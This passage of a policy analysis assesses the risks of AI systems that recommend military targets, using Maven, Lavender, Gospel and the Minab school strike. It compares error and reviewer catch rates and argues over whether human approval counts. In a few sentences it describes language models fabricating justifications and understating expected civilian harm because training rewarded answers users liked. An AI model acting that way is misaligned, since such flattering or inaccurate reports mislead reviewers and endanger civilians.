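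The case is weaker where a state would gain by cheating. A state gains little by secretly letting a missile-defence gun run without supervision, so others can accept its word. But a secret ability to hunt soldiers without human approval could decide a battle in which both sides are jamming each other's drones, so each government would have reason to suspect the other of keeping the software ready to install. The ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the ICRC most wants to add, may therefore be among the hardest to verify. Rules on duration and place fall in between, because breaking them brings some advantage but leaves traces an opponent can see.

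## Do the same factors work for AI that only advises?

Much military AI only finds, ranks or recommends targets, and a person formally decides whether to attack them. The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon excludes this software, and both Panwar and Shanahan rank its risk below that of every weapon. But if the person approves a mistaken recommendation, the people at the target are in as much danger as if a machine had fired by itself. The four factors still help separate safer systems from more dangerous ones, but assessors have to measure them differently.

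### Maven, Lavender and Gospel

The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir supplies to the US military. Such systems combine satellite images, intelligence reports, the positions of friendly units and other data, then suggest which threats to attack and which units could attack them. Once a commander has decided, the systems can also write and send the order. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, report that a US Army corps using Maven in 2022 needed 20 people for the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in Iraq in 2003.

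The United States relied on Maven in its war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. Reports differ on how many of these targets the AI proposed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* states that Claude, Anthropic's language model, working within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

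Israel has used two systems with narrower jobs, Lavender and Gospel. As Wood and colleagues describe them, Lavender gives people a risk score based on their phone use, social media connections and changes of address, and flags those who score highest as possible targets. Gospel recommends buildings, tunnels and other structures as targets. Israel says that a person must approve every lethal or destructive action. Most public information about Lavender comes from reporters' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, so outsiders cannot check its error rate.

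### The strike on a school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed at least 157 people, most of them children, according to Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties. The US military has not officially accepted responsibility, though its regional commander testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

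US databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had flagged changes there in 2019, but The Decoder, relaying the Los Angeles Times, reports that nobody saw the note and that the military's systems did not share data. Sources told CNN's Cohen that senior commanders were rushing to provide targets and so bypassed database alerts that intelligence about possible Iranian targets was severely out of date (*US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

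How much AI contributed to the Minab strike is unresolved. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site, but the Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Erfan's headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), names only AI, though the Bloomberg findings he summarises list flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts as well as overreliance on AI.

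### Carrying over the four factors

#### Predictability: error rate and explanation

When AI only advises, predictability means how often the software is wrong and whether a reviewer can tell why it made a recommendation. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. At those rates, an analyst who accepted every Maven identification would make about 40 mistakes per 100 objects instead of 16. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. Maven has changed since then, so these rates may no longer hold, but a single average would still not show how accuracy varies with weather and visibility.

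Explanations matter more for AI that only advises than for a ship's gun that fires only over empty sea. A recommendation can be about a building anywhere in the war zone, so the reviewer needs to see the evidence behind it. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (2025) warns that language models can fabricate justifications and make users more willing to accept wrong advice. Evidence the reviewer can inspect, such as a dated photograph, is therefore more useful than a well-written explanation from the model.

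CSET also separates predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people. Software can calculate where a missile will land far more reliably than it can forecast what an enemy commander will do, because there is little data on such decisions and no accurate model of them. An error rate measured on the first task therefore can't be used to estimate the error rate on the second.

#### Target: what the software recommends

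Some advice has nothing to do with targets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose software that would plan ammunition resupply for artillery units, and a mistake could leave soldiers short of shells without directly endangering civilians. Among systems that do recommend targets, the ranking is similar to the one for weapons, and people are again the hardest targets to verify.

Lavender's inputs can be ambiguous. Someone who changes address often may be a fighter in hiding or part of a family fleeing bombardment. Even a correct score describes past behaviour, and the person may since have been wounded or have surrendered.

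A person who watches the target just before the strike can notice this, so the case for a complete ban is weaker for advisory systems than for autonomous weapons. If nobody checks the target between the score and the strike, the case is equally strong for both.

#### Duration: two clocks

The risk of acting on a recommendation depends on how old its information is, as well as how much time people have to check it. In Minab, the warning about the site was more than six years old when the missiles struck. The same delay would matter much less for a mountain bunker, while a recommendation to attack a parked truck might be out of date within minutes. A classification scheme could set an expiry time for each kind of target, after which someone must verify the target again using new evidence.

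The second clock is the time reviewers have for each target. Working hours are a better guide to this than the pace of strikes, which was a thousand in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, because many people work at once and planners probably prepared many of the targets before the war. If 20 people each spent a 12-hour day checking 1,000 targets, they would have 240 hours in total, or just over 14 minutes per target. A staff of 2,000 would have 24 hours per target. These figures show how a hundredfold cut in staff reduces the time available, but they combine one corps's staffing with a whole war's first-day total, so they do not describe how anyone reviewed the Iranian targets.

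A longer review gives a mobile target, such as a truck, more time to drive away, so reviewers need to look again just before the strike.

#### Environment: the data behind the advice

An advisory system depends on data for its picture of the operating environment, so using it where the records are old, sparse or one-sided is like flying a munition over unfamiliar ground. CSET points out that commanders struggle to get accurate data even on their own forces, and that enemy deception and the placement of sensors can skew what the software receives. Wood and colleagues warn that software for summarising intercepted Russian speech might flag a harmless local expression as suspicious if its developers trained it poorly on the dialect.

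The physical surroundings still matter once a weapon is on its way, so assessors need to record the number of civilians nearby as well as the quality of the data.

### Do advisory systems always belong below weapons?

The usual rule ranks every advisory system below every weapon. Shanahan puts it cautiously, requiring thorough testing of critical decision support systems but suggesting that risk tolerance "might be higher" for them than for weapons. An invented example shows where the rule breaks down. Suppose a system recommends 1,000 targets, 10% of the recommendations are wrong, and reviewers catch half of the errors:

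Wrongful approvals = recommendations × error rate × share of errors missed

1,000 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 50

Now suppose that, in the same campaign, a supervised gun on a warship fires at 20 objects. It misidentifies 1% of them, and its supervisor never reacts in time to stop a mistake:

20 × 0.01 = 0.2

The advisory system leads to 250 times as many wrongful approvals as the gun makes wrongful engagements, even though a person approves each of the system's targets. Much of the difference comes from volume. If the gun were wrong 10% of the time, it would make only two wrongful engagements. The advisory system's error rate would have to fall to 0.04% to match the gun's original number of wrongful engagements without a change in the system's volume or reviewers.

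The gap narrows if each mistake by the automatic system kills more people than each mistake by the advisory one. Some air defence systems, such as Patriot and Aegis, can automatically engage aircraft as well as missiles, and one mistake could bring down an airliner. If each of the 0.2 expected wrongful engagements killed 200 people, the expected toll would be 40 deaths. Fifty wrongful strikes that each killed two civilians would cause 100 deaths. The advisory system would still be more dangerous, but by a factor of 2.5 instead of 250.

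The software should also be compared with how staff would have chosen targets without it. Suppose staff would have proposed 100 targets with a 15% error rate, and reviewers again caught half of the errors. That would have left 7.5 wrongful approvals. The software is more accurate per target but leads to almost seven times as many wrongful approvals, because it proposes ten times as many targets. These figures don't show whether the extra strikes bring enough military benefit. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

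The share of errors that reviewers catch matters as much as the software's accuracy:

| Recommendations | Software error rate | Errors caught | Wrongful approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 90% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 50% | 50 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 10% | 90 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 50% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 10% | 18 |

In the last row, the software makes a fifth as many mistakes as in the 10% cases, but reviewers who have come to trust it catch only one error in ten. Wrongful approvals fall from 50 to 18, but would have fallen to 10 if the reviewers had stayed as alert as before.

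### How often do people accept bad advice?

CSET warns that users of decision support systems, especially under stress, can show automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and confirmation bias, the tendency to accept advice that fits what they already believe. To assign such systems to risk tiers, however, regulators need to know how often these biases lead to mistakes. Public accounts of the Iran war give the number of targets struck, but not how many recommendations reviewers rejected or how many of the approved ones were wrong.

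Minab is a single case, so it can't be used to estimate a rate either. It also doesn't fully fit the idea that people simply defer to machines. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, the alerts that commanders ignored were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform. If so, the commanders ignored the system's warnings while acting on its target data. Pressure to strike quickly may therefore be as dangerous as misplaced trust.

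Armed forces could measure the catch rate in exercises by planting known errors among real recommendations without telling the reviewers which ones they were. If reviewers caught 10 of 20 planted errors, the true rate would probably lie between about 30% and 70%. For the 1,000 recommendations above, that would mean 30 to 70 wrongful approvals. With 200 planted errors and 100 caught, the range would narrow to roughly 43–57%. The exercise would have to reproduce wartime speed, since a catch rate measured at a slower pace would overstate how well reviewers perform in war.

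Results from real strikes would help too, but only if someone investigates them. Cohen reports that, as of early July 2026, the Pentagon had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that almost always follows a noteworthy strike. A US official said an independent investigation had replaced it. The military command responsible for the war had restricted access to that investigation's interviews, so officers still launching strikes could not learn from them.

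### Can a human decision be made to count?

The best argument for ranking advisory AI as less risky than autonomous weapons is that a person can reject a recommendation before anyone is hurt. Unlike the user of an autonomous weapon, that person knows which building or person would be attacked, and can ask for a new photograph, consult a lawyer or wait. Treating all advisory AI as strictly as weapons would also burden software that only schedules repairs.

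Armed forces can also strengthen this check. After Minab, the US military and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, which can now flag inconsistencies in the underlying intelligence and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which relays Bloomberg. The military also tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. But Maven cannot correct the official databases itself, so a person still has to act on what it flags.

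*AI Decision Support Systems* (Rosen and Anderson-Samways) calls the presumption behind the rule "flawed". By the time a reviewer sees a ranked list, the software has already selected the options and the evidence shown with them. It may also understate the expected civilian harm because its training rewarded answers that users liked. The reviewer can still formally say no but may have little basis for doing so.

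In *Maven's dawn* (2026), for example, Shabibi describes how an early version of Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed during the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. A commander called in an attack, which killed two men and tore off a third man's arm. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. Nobody else had been tracking the vehicle, so there was little independent information to check the detection against. Shabibi also finds no evidence that early use of Maven in Somalia reduced civilian harm.

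Adding reviewers does not always help. If a second reviewer independently caught half of the errors that the first one missed, the 50 wrongful approvals in the example would fall to 25. But if both relied on the same outdated database, both could mistake a school for a naval base, and the second review would not catch the error. A second review is useful when it draws on different evidence, such as a recent photograph or a local map.

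Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to these systems, name a person accountable for each engagement, and require operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at every stage of the targeting process. If there were three stages and each review took ten minutes, reviewing 1,000 targets would take 500 hours. A large staff could do that, but armed forces would lose some of the speed and savings they bought the software for. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). A rule requiring approval would not address their concern unless it also limited the number of targets or guaranteed time for review.

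### Other ways to group advisory systems

CSET organises the risks around three questions rather than levels: whether the system's task is well defined, whether its data support its conclusions, and what the person and the machine can do together. Its recommendations come close to a conditional tier, since commanders would decide when, where and in what context their staff may use a system, and would adjust its settings as conditions change. Operators involved in lethal decisions would have to pass an examination, and units would regularly renew their certification. This approach covers data and human review better than Panwar's two advisory levels do, but CSET does not specify when a system becomes too dangerous to use.

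Wood and colleagues group systems by what they do, and argue that criticisms of one type may not apply to another. Racial bias is a serious worry for facial recognition software but much less so for software that transcribes radio traffic. People may be tempted to let a program that nominates targets decide who should die, whereas an anti-tank missile that homes in on a chosen vehicle raises mainly questions of reliability. On this view, some advisory systems pose moral problems that some weapons do not, so it is misleading to rank all weapons above all advisory systems on a single scale.

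Wood and colleagues consider target nomination more fraught than intelligence processing, though they acknowledge that both kinds of software can make the same mistake. The two differ in how close their output is to a strike. A program that labels a building "naval base" in a database may seem harmless until another program uses the label to recommend an attack, so assessors should trace the data to its final use.

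Grouping by function also fails if the function changes. Maven began as a tool for analysing video, but operators later used it for targeting. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, call this "intention creep" and argue that it should require a new legal review. They add that Lavender and Gospel could in principle pass such a review as designed, because the problem is more how an army uses them and how many targets they generate. A tier for advisory software would therefore need to state the permitted use, the maximum number of recommendations per reviewer and the oldest data allowed.

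The boundary between advisory AI and weapons may not last either. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, by Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, reports that developers have begun to advertise automated systems that would both analyse battlefield data and act on it. If such a system sent its own strike orders and a person had only a few seconds to object, assessors should classify it together with the weapons it commands.
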